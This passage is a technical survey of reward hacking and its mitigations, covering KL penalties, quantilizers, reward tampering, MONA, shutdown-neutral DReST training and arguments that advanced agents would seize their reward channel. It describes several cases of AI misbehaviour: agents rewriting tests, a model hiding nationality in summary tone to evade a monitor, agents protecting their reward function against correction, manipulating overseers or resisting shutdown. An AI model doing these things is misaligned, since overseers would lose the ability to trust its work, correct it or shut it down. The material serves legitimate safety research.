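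p(a) = p₀(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(b) e^(r(b)/β).

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. If the base policy gives an action zero probability, that probability stays at zero, whatever the action's reward.

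### When a ceiling limits the policy

The formula shows when a reward ceiling does restrict behaviour. Suppose all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and call the difference R. Z is an average of e^(r/β) over the base policy, so it is at least e^(r_min/β), while e^(r(a)/β) is at most e^(r_max/β). Dividing one by the other gives

p(a) / p₀(a) ≤ e^(R/β).

No action becomes more than e^(R/β) times as likely as it was under the base policy. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, so R = 1, and the designer wants an action with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy to have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance after training. Then 1/β must be at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so β must be at least 0.145.

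The bound needs both the ceiling and the penalty, because β is zero without the penalty and R may have no limit without the ceiling. A floor matters less, because Z is also at least e^(r̄/β), where r̄ is the base policy's average reward. The ratio therefore can't exceed e^((r_max − r̄)/β), however low the worst rewards are.

The bound applies only to the exact optimum, and training may not reach it. For the coding agent with β at 0.1, R is 0.4, so the optimal policy rewrites the tests at most 5.5 per cent of the time. The base policy scores 0.620 on the penalised objective and the optimal policy scores 0.652. But a policy that rewrites the tests 20 per cent of the time, and otherwise divides its choices between the two honest fixes as the optimum does, scores 0.631. Training could move from the base policy to this one, improving the objective all the way, and produce an agent that rewrites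 the tests far more often than the bound allows.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compared real algorithms with the theoretical optimum on two tasks, giving safe answers and writing summaries. GRPO and the older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) earned substantially less reward than the optimum for the same KL divergence. Best-of-n sampling came close to the optimum.

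R also grows when rewards add up over many steps. In such tasks, the best penalised policy weighs each action by its value, which *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) describes as the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. If each step can earn between 0 and 1, the total over 100 steps can range from 0 to 100. With β at 1, an action in a one-step task can become at most 2.7 times more likely than under the trusted policy. Over 100 steps the limit is e^100, or about 10^43, which is too high to restrict the policy in practice. A designer who wants a useful limit has to cap the total reward for the task, because capping the reward for each step still lets the total grow.

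### The coding agent with a penalty and a cap

The table shows the best penalised policy for the three plans.

| Rule | Ordinary fix | Careful fix | Rewriting the tests | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.618 |
| β = 0.2 | 76.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% | 0.636 |
| β = 0.1 | 53.4% | 43.4% | 3.2% | 0.635 |
| β = 0.05 | 9.7% | 58.2% | 32.1% | 0.203 |
| β = 0.05, reward capped at 0.8 | 14.2% | 85.0% | 0.9% | 0.756 |

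With the penalty alone, the expected true reward peaks at about 0.642, near β = 0.13. Weakening the penalty raises the odds of the careful fix relative to the ordinary one, but it raises the odds of rewriting the tests even more. By β = 0.05, the agent rewrites them about a third of the time.

Adding the cap changes this by giving the careful fix and the rewritten tests the same reward, so their odds stay at 99 to 1 for any β. The designer can safely weaken the penalty until the agent almost never makes ordinary fixes. As the penalty approaches zero, the expected true reward approaches 0.782.

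Combining the cap with the penalty also solves a problem that the cap alone did not. When the careful fix fell slightly short one time in twenty, a pure maximiser rewrote the tests to gain 0.01. With β at 0.05, a gain of 0.01 multiplies the odds of rewriting by only e^0.2, or 1.22, and the agent rewrites the tests 1.0 per cent of the time instead of 0.9. The cap shrinks the incentive to rewrite the tests, and the penalty ensures that the remaining incentive has little effect on the agent's behaviour, provided β is large compared with that incentive.

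The designer still has to set the cap at roughly the right level. With β at 0.05, a cap of 0.9 gives an expected true reward of 0.665, because it leaves some extra reward for rewriting. A cap of 0.7 gives 0.682, because it removes half of the extra reward for careful work.

Testing a value of β in advance can give misleading results. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that one can estimate the effect of the optimal penalised policy without any training, by drawing answers from the base model and weighting each by e^(r/β). The estimate is good for rewards that the sample represents fairly. In the coding agent example, however, most samples of 100 plans would contain no rewritten tests. If the designer drew such a sample, with the two honest plans in their usual proportions, they would predict a true reward of 0.77 at β = 0.05 even if they knew the true reward of every plan in it, whereas the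 policy's actual true reward is 0.203.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits the change in probability directly. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a program that must win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions the base policy might take by their proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability, and picks among them in proportion to their probability under that policy. With q = 1 it copies the base policy, and as q shrinks it approaches a maximiser limited to actions the base policy might take.

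For the coding agent with q = 0.1, the top tenth consists of rewriting the tests, with a probability of 0.001, and the careful fix, with a probability of 0.099. The quantilizer multiplies both probabilities by ten, so it rewrites the tests 1 per cent of the time and makes the careful fix 99 per cent of the time. Its expected true reward is 0.782.

Its guarantee concerns hidden cost, meaning harm that the proxy leaves out. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, and assume it is never negative. The quantilizer either drops an action or multiplies its probability by at most 1/q, so its probability Q(a) is at most p₀(a)/q. Therefore

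Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p₀(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. In the example, rewriting the tests has a hidden cost of 2, the gap between its proxy reward of 1 and its true reward of −1. The base policy's expected hidden cost is 0.002 and the quantilizer's is 0.02. This is ten times as much, the most the bound allows, so no tighter general bound is possible.

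The proof uses only the limit on how much more likely an action can become, so it also applies to the exact KL-penalised optimum, with e^(R/β) in place of 1/q. To get the same tenfold guarantee for the coding agent, the designer would set β to 0.174. The expected true reward would then be 0.638, below the quantilizer's 0.782, because the penalised policy still mostly makes ordinary fixes.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in one sense, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the result. Suppose the designer knows only that the base policy's expected hidden cost is below some limit. That cost could all come from the action whose probability the new policy raises by the largest factor, so that factor determines the guarantee. Among policies with the same largest factor, the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward.

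How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply in the comments on a newsletter from the research group Forethought. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n sampling as a simpler method that is almost as good. It has the same kind of guarantee, because an action can only be chosen if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-10 therefore limits the hidden harm to ten times that of the base policy, as a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does. The coding agent rewrites the tests 1 per cent of the time under either method, but its expected true reward is lower with best-of-10, at 0.712.

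The guarantee also assumes that the proxy errs in only one direction. Carey points out that demonstrators may do useful things that the proxy doesn't count. For example, programmers might leave helpful comments in their code, and a quantilizer that ranks changes by passing tests could select the changes without comments. If an action can have a hidden benefit of up to c, Carey's version of the theorem lowers the guaranteed performance by c(1 − q)/q, which is 9c when q is 0.1. If hidden benefits and hidden costs are both unlimited, only pure imitation of the base policy has any guarantee.

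Carey tested quantilizers on three modified games, with 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations per game. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. Carey built each quantilizer by ranking the demonstrations by proxy reward and training a network to imitate the best ones. In all three games, agents trained to maximise the proxy scored well on it but badly on the true measure, and the quantilizers beat them on the true measure. But only the hopping robot with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

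### Repeated choices

When an agent quantilizes every decision, the factor 1/q applies each time. How much this matters depends on whether the harm builds up gradually or needs a particular sequence of actions.

If the coding agent fixes 100 unrelated bugs with q = 0.1, the chance that it rewrites the tests at least once is 63 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for the base policy. Its expected total cost is still only ten times the base policy's, because the total is the sum of the costs of separate mistakes. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to tasks with many steps, under an independence assumption about costs. It also shows that a computer can find the resulting policy in polynomial time, so finding it is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

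The tenfold limit fails if the harm requires several actions in a row. Suppose a disaster takes five steps, and the base policy takes each of them one time in ten, so it completes all five once in 100,000 attempts. If each step has the highest proxy reward available, an agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.1 takes all five every time. In general, quantilizing each of T decisions can make a harmful sequence up to (1/q)^T times as likely. The designer can restore the limit of 1/q by having the agent rank complete plans and choose once, but the agent must then commit to a plan for the whole task, including what it will do in each situation that might arise.

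### Rare but enormous errors

How well a KL penalty works depends heavily on the size of the largest errors in the proxy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−kt). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

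Suppose, for example, that the chance of an answer's proxy reward exceeding t is 1/t³. A policy could raise the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which would add at least 10 to the average reward for a penalty of about 0.15 nats. Or it could raise the probability of rewards above 100,000 to one in 10,000, which would also add at least 10, but for a penalty of only 0.0024 nats. The penalty for the same gain shrinks as the answers become rarer and more extreme. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the penalty would be about 10 nats for either change.

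In the second case the policy behaves like the base policy 9,999 times out of 10,000. Unless the true reward is also heavy-tailed, such a small change hardly affects it, even though the proxy reward can rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although in their theorem the true reward merely fails to improve. They point out that the theorem shows only that such policies exist, so training may not find them. With a fixed β, they think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence both become very large. They are more worried about designs that hold the KL divergence at a fixed value, because the agent can then raise its proxy reward only by making better use of the same amount of divergence.

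The theorem doesn't apply to a bounded reward, since a bounded quantity can't be heavy-tailed. The bound has to apply to the reward for each outcome. If the designer instead puts the *average* reward through a function that levels off, a policy can still get nearly the maximum by very rarely giving an answer with an enormous score, and the penalty then favours leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

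Bounding the reward can cause a different problem if the stakes really are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose returns include rare, enormous gains and losses. If its reward is clipped, the agent has no incentive to take them into account.

They also checked two reward models for heavy tails, the larger with 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a language model, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring text 1 per cent of the time would have moved the policy about 13 nats from the trusted one and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of reward, such as profits or the results of long tasks,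 and a stronger search might have found worse texts.

Light-tailed errors alone don't make a proxy safe either. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of true quality. But the true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent. The coding agent has the same problem, because its proxy's only error is no larger than 2 but falls on the worst plan.

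It is also not enough for the errors to average out at every level of quality. Suppose scores are noisy for mediocre answers and exact for all others. Nearly all the answers with extremely high scores will then be mediocre ones that were scored too high by chance, because large errors are more common than answers that deserve such scores.

### When the base policy is an imitation

The case for tying an agent to a base policy depends on people trusting the base policy. For language models, the people who wrote the training text or the demonstrations may be trustworthy, but the base policy is a network that imitates them. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that the difference between the people and the network matters most in unfamiliar situations.

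KL divergence isn't an ordinary distance, since two policies can both be close to a third and infinitely far from each other. Suppose a trusted person never deletes a backup, but the imitator gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand because it can't rule deletion out. The imitator is still a good model of the person. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from it but an infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes deletes a backup and the person never does.

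Cohen and colleagues then consider an ideal imitator, which considers every possible computer program as an explanation of how people behave and gives more weight to shorter programs. For every program that describes a person well, there is another that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then maximises the reward. The second program is only slightly longer if the event and the reward are simple to describe. Because the event has never happened, past behaviour fits both programs equally well. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator must give the second program at least 2^−20 of the weight of the first, about one in a million.

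An agent can wait for the new event and then follow the reward-maximising program for as long as it runs, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, or 14 nats. This limit doesn't depend on how much human behaviour the imitator was trained on. More data makes simple new events harder to find, but so slowly that, according to Cohen and colleagues, the safe KL budget hardly grows.

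They looked for a similar effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, which played a teacher talking to a student. A second program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and the teacher was allowed a total KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also stayed silent, and each empty reply got a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because the model gives further silence a high probability once a pattern of silence exists. GPT-3.5-turbo, comparing pairs of transcripts, preferred the original model to the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time.

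With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently, but it still used nearly all of its budget to move towards silence. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 teachers in the training data would keep saying nothing to an unhappy student. If they are right, the trained agent was close to the base model but much further from the people it imitated.

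The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that training can steer an imitator towards simple behaviour that people rarely display, while keeping the KL divergence small. It doesn't show that a capable agent would wait for a new event and then take control of its reward, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's models are too weak to test this. The ideal imitator is also a mathematical construction that no computer can run.

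One proposal is to tie the agent to a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the trusted person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three explanations put the chance of deleting a backup at 2 per cent, 1 per cent and zero, the imitator uses zero. As long as the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so a KL budget measured from the imitator is at least as strict as the same budget measured from the person.

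The probabilities can now add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. It might have to ask often in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues didn't test the design because nobody knows a practical way to approximate the pessimistic imitator.

### Measuring distance by where the agent ends up

Limiting a different measure of distance can make things worse. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation, which here is the share of probability that moves from one action to another. If the designer lets the coding agent move 10 per cent of its probability, the agent moves that entire 10 per cent to rewriting the tests, because this plan has the highest reward. It then rewrites them 10.1 per cent of the time, though the base policy almost never does. A KL limit is safer in this respect because making rare actions common increases KL more.

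*Correlated Proxies* identifies a weakness in the way developers usually apply KL divergence. They compare the probabilities of actions in each situation, but small differences in actions can add up to a large difference in results. In a simulation of people with type 1 diabetes, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A trained policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

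The remedy is to compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. *Correlated Proxies* also replaces KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of p(a)/p₀(a) under the new policy, minus one. A policy that always rewrites the tests has about three times the KL divergence of one that always makes the careful fix, but about 110 times the χ² (999 compared with 9.1), so χ² penalises very unusual behaviour much more heavily.

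The method rests on a definition of a good proxy, one that correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy reaches. Call the correlation r, and let σ be the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy. For any policy that stays within what the base policy might do,

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is guaranteed to achieve a higher true reward than the base policy. In the coding example, r is 0.62 because the one bad plan in a thousand lowers it from 1. For a policy that always makes the careful fix, the formula guarantees an improvement in true reward of at least 0.073. The actual improvement is 0.182.

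The designer has to know r to use the formula, and an estimate from a sample can be wrong. If the sample contained no rewritten tests, the designer would estimate r as 1, and the formula would give no penalty.

*Correlated Proxies* tested the approach in four simulated environments. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs. Higher (less negative) numbers are better. Action-level KL is the usual penalty, and occupancy χ² compares both situations and actions.

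| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action-level KL | Occupancy χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes (grid world) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the base policy. The usual penalty prevented this, but on the pandemic and glucose tasks the agent did only about as well as the base policy. With the occupancy penalty, the agent did better than the base policy in all four environments. These figures use the best strength for each kind of penalty, chosen by looking at the true reward, which a designer usually can't do. However, the occupancy penalties seemed to work over a wider range of strengths than the usual one.

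For a chatbot that writes a single reply, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures. A fifth experiment, with a language model, therefore tested only the change from KL to χ². The median true reward was 16.37 for the base policy, 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ². The difference between KL and χ² is small given how much the KL runs varied. The case for occupancy measures is stronger for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because their early actions affect the situations they face later.

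Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that the guarantee is weak in the worst case. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable true reward that has the assumed correlation. For the policy that always makes the careful fix, their formula raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.073 to 0.104. In five environments, their method also earned more than the *Correlated Proxies* method under the worst-case reward. But a correlation measured under the base policy doesn't constrain the reward in situations that the base policy never reaches, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low. Their guarantee, like the earlier one, therefore covers only policies that avoid those situations.

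## The view that reward should cover only a short period and a closed channel

A limit on the policy makes every unusual plan rare, including the good ones. Another approach lets the agent behave unusually but removes what it could gain from two kinds of harmful plan, however capable it is. If the coding agent's reward for a bug fix is final by the end of the day, the agent gains nothing from a scheme that would benefit it only next month, such as taking over the servers it will work on. If the tests sit on a machine that the agent can't write to, it can't raise its score by rewriting them.

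Each restriction covers a gap in the other. If the channel were open, an agent with short episodes could still tamper with its score before an episode ends. An agent with no time limit might find it worthwhile to spend months breaking into a closed channel.

The time limit has to be a sharp cut-off. A discount factor of 0.9 per step reduces a reward 100 steps away to about 0.00003 of its value, but a scheme that yields a reward of a million at that point would still be worth about 27 now. If rewards stop counting after ten steps, a reward at step 100 is worth nothing, whatever its size.

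### Corrupted reward channels

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues defined the problem mathematically. Each situation s has a true reward, and a corruption function C_s turns it into the reward the agent observes. Where the channel works, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that C_s turns every true reward there into the maximum, 1. The same definition covers software bugs, deceived supervisors, the CoastRunners boat and agents that take over their own reward channel.

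Corruption is harder to handle than noise. Random errors average out over many attempts, but the shower gives the same false reading every time. Everitt and colleagues proved that no agent can reliably learn to overcome corruption without further assumptions. For every possible world there is a mirror world in which a situation worth r is really worth 1 − r, but the corruption also differs, so the agent observes the same numbers. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other. Its worst-case shortfall from the best policy is at least half of the largest shortfall that any policy could have. In the robot's case, it can't tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

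The designer therefore has to supply outside knowledge. Everitt and colleagues assume that the channel is sound in certain safe situations, such as the laboratory, and that only a limited number of other situations are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that observed and true rewards never differ by much, but all of their examples violate that assumption. Even with limited corruption and an easy environment, an agent that reasons about corruption can do almost as badly as possible. A quantilizer, which would choose at random among situations with high observed rewards, can help if far more of those situations are sound than corrupt.

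### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways for an agent to interfere with its reward channel. For the coding agent, the reward function is the line of code that counts passing tests, and its input is the list of test results. Editing that line to return full marks is reward function tampering. Rewriting the tests is input tampering, because the line still counts correctly but the results no longer show whether the software works. The agent could also write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Securing the channel doesn't prevent this, because the agent is exploiting a poor measure without tampering with anything.

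They analyse both problems with causal influence diagrams, which show decisions, rewards and other relevant facts as nodes, and causal influence as arrows. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that influence is possible.

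In the paper's running example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's action can affect the next reward function and, through it, the next reward, so the best plan is to set both rewards to +1 and push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

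In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in which the agent scores all future situations with its current reward function. This removes that arrow, because tomorrow's function no longer directly affects any reward that today's agent counts. But a longer path remains, because today's action can affect tomorrow's reward function, which affects tomorrow's action, which affects a situation that today's function scores. The agent therefore has a reason to protect its current reward function, since a different one would lead it to undo its work. On the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

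To cut this path as well, the agent must plan as if today's function would guide all its future actions, although it won't. Such an agent has no reason to influence its reward function in either direction. It doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds. The result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent might change the function if other people could inspect it, to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

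One solution to input tampering is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. If the agent tapes pictures of diamonds over its camera lens, the camera will show diamonds, but if the agent knows it put the pictures there, it won't believe it has collected any diamonds. This solution requires the reward function to read the agent's beliefs correctly, which is hard if the agent is a large neural network.

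These designs aim to give the agent no reason to interfere with the channel, rather than simply locking it. Everitt and colleagues prefer this approach because they don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely. As agents become more capable, they may find ways around most defences. The analysis covers agents that plan for a stated objective, and it doesn't help if the reward function is wrong to begin with.

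### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied the time limit to language models at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the reward for that step plus the rewards for all later steps. MONA adjusts it to increase only

immediate reward + overseer's approval.

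The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and it must not depend on what actually happens. The agent can learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

Suppose a coding agent first writes tests, then writes a program and gets a reward if the program passes them. Ordinary training passes some credit for the second step back to the first, so it rewards the agent for writing easy tests. Under MONA, the agent's only reward for the tests is the approval they get when it writes them. Farquhar and colleagues used a causal influence diagram to prove that this removes the incentive to influence later situations and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step.

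The first experiment used this task, with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024. A second copy of the model checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. Asked to write a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. Over ten training runs per method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

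In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed the nationality labels, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent's performance did not drop sharply, and that agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

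The third experiment was a small grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, while MONA pushed only one. A further test started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed this behaviour. This suggests MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

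The benefit disappeared when approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used its score as the approval. The agent again learned to hint at the nationality, because the hints changed the frozen model's decisions.

The rule against using results can also limit a MONA agent's performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of such a move wouldn't approve it, so a MONA agent would probably never learn it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn from that point on, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But they don't recommend MONA for current systems, where developers can still mostly detect and correct reward hacking.

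MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected answers to its tests. The designer has to keep steps short enough for an overseer to judge, and nobody knows how short that is for a very capable agent.

All three successes came from settings the researchers had built to contain a multi-step hack. In a fourth setting, an auction game, they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders sometimes tried this but never settled on it, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

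### The boxed episodic agent

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter combined a short period with a closed channel in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). In their design, a human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer, gives it tasks and enters the rewards. Opening the door ends the episode. The agent maximises reward only for the current episode, so nothing that happens outside after that can affect its total. Its answers may still influence the world through what the operator does with them, but the agent gets no reward for this.

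The design assumes that the isolation is complete. A subtler problem is that the agent learns from experience how rewards arise, and a mistaken explanation can fit all of that experience. The agent might conclude that the reward is whatever the operator types, or that it depends on a record outside the room that has always matched what the operator typed. An agent that believed the second explanation would have a reason to influence the outside world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter therefore give less weight to explanations that take more computer memory to simulate. They assume that simulating both the room and events outside it takes more memory than accurately simulating the room alone.

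Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes takes over to help it explore, and that the mentor takes over less and less often. By penalising memory strongly enough, the designer can bring the probability that the agent eventually settles on explanations in which the outside world doesn't matter as close to 1 as they like. But the proof puts no limit on how long this takes, so it doesn't rule out bad behaviour early on. The algorithm is also an idealisation that no practical computer could run.

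A short episode also limits what the agent can accomplish. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to a related proposal to give the agent a goal that makes it prefer to shut down after a set time. There may be no duration that is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe. They instead propose leaving the time before shutdown open and training the agent not to care how long it is.

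### Neutrality about how long to run

The agent should have preferences about how to spend a given amount of time, but none about how much time it gets. Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. Their reward, called DReST (discounted reward for same-length trajectories), pays less when the agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent plays a series of runs in the same environment, and on run i it earns

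λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collects, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. The number of available lengths is k, and a is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the chosen length. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1.

With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, repeating the first run's length on the second run multiplies the reward by 0.95, while switching multiplies it by 1.05. An agent that chose the same length 64 times would earn only 3.6 per cent of the normal reward on its last run. Even if it always collected as much as possible, it would earn 18.8 over the whole series, whereas choosing the length by a fair coin toss before each run would earn 66.9 on average. The agent can't alternate, because the designer prevents it from remembering earlier runs. The best policy is therefore to choose the length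 at random and then collect as much as possible in the time available.

In the main test, a button on a small grid extended the run from four steps to eight and brought a more valuable coin within reach. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0 (always the same run length) to 1 (both lengths equally likely), and usefulness as the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length it had chosen. The DReST agents averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for the ordinary agents.

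For a real task, the designer may not know m, the most an agent could achieve in a given time, so Thornley and colleagues tried leaving it out. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the coin for one length was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the coin for the other. An agent with a neutrality of 0.5 is still strongly biased, since it chooses one of the two lengths only about 11 per cent of the time.

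In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. They used two algorithms to train neural networks on many grids, then tested them on 200 others. DReST agents scored 0.74 for usefulness, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for ordinary agents. They scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while ordinary agents scored zero. The small language model Llama-3.2-3B, trained on written versions of the grids, chose the longer run in 436 of 1,000 new prompts and the shorter one in 564. It picked the best available coin every time.

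Getting from neutrality to accepting shutdown takes a further argument, because in practice an agent can usually change only the probability of being shut down. Thornley and colleagues argue that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to change that probability, just as it would be odd to decide something by tossing a coin and then pay to bias the coin. Resisting shutdown nearly always means giving something up, so the agent wouldn't resist.

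So far, the evidence supports only part of this argument. Cullen and colleagues gave language models 100 prompts in which they could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer raised the expected reward but reduced oversight, while the alternative kept oversight and earned more for any given length of run. Ordinary models chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time, and DReST models 47 per cent. This is a large improvement, but a neutral agent should almost never choose to influence the overseer. We would expect a rate near one half if the models had learned to choose at random whenever a prompt resembled their training. Cullen and colleagues plan to test neutrality in environments with uncertain outcomes, which would help to distinguish neutrality from random choice.

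### Would an advanced agent intervene anyway?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent would probably try to take control of its reward. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can't tell from past experience whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If this raises its reward, the agent has a reason to keep the paper there and to stop anyone from removing it. As with Bostrom's paperclip target, capping the reward at 1 doesn't remove the incentive to make getting it more certain.

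The argument depends on six assumptions, in paraphrase:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its surroundings.
2. When it is uncertain, it weighs the costs and benefits of learning more and acts rationally on the result.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the intended hypothesis (the number on the box) over the physical one (the number the camera sees).
4. Testing which hypothesis is right costs it little.
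5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in a game that it is possible to win.

Several of the designs above work by breaking one of these assumptions or by changing the agent's goal. The boxed agent has few actions and little time, so the fifth assumption may fail, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne treat this agent as a possible exception. Schmidhuber's agent evaluates plans with the reward function it already has, so it doesn't need to guess where its reward signal comes from. MONA removes the benefit of multi-step interventions but not of single-step ones.

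Critics can also reject the third assumption, because nobody knows which hypothesis a trained neural network would favour. A more basic objection is that training may not produce an agent that plans for reward at all.

Penalising early attempts at tampering is a weaker reply. If someone takes the paper away and enters a zero, the agent learns that this attempt failed, which fits both hypotheses. It may conclude that tampering works only when nobody can reverse it.

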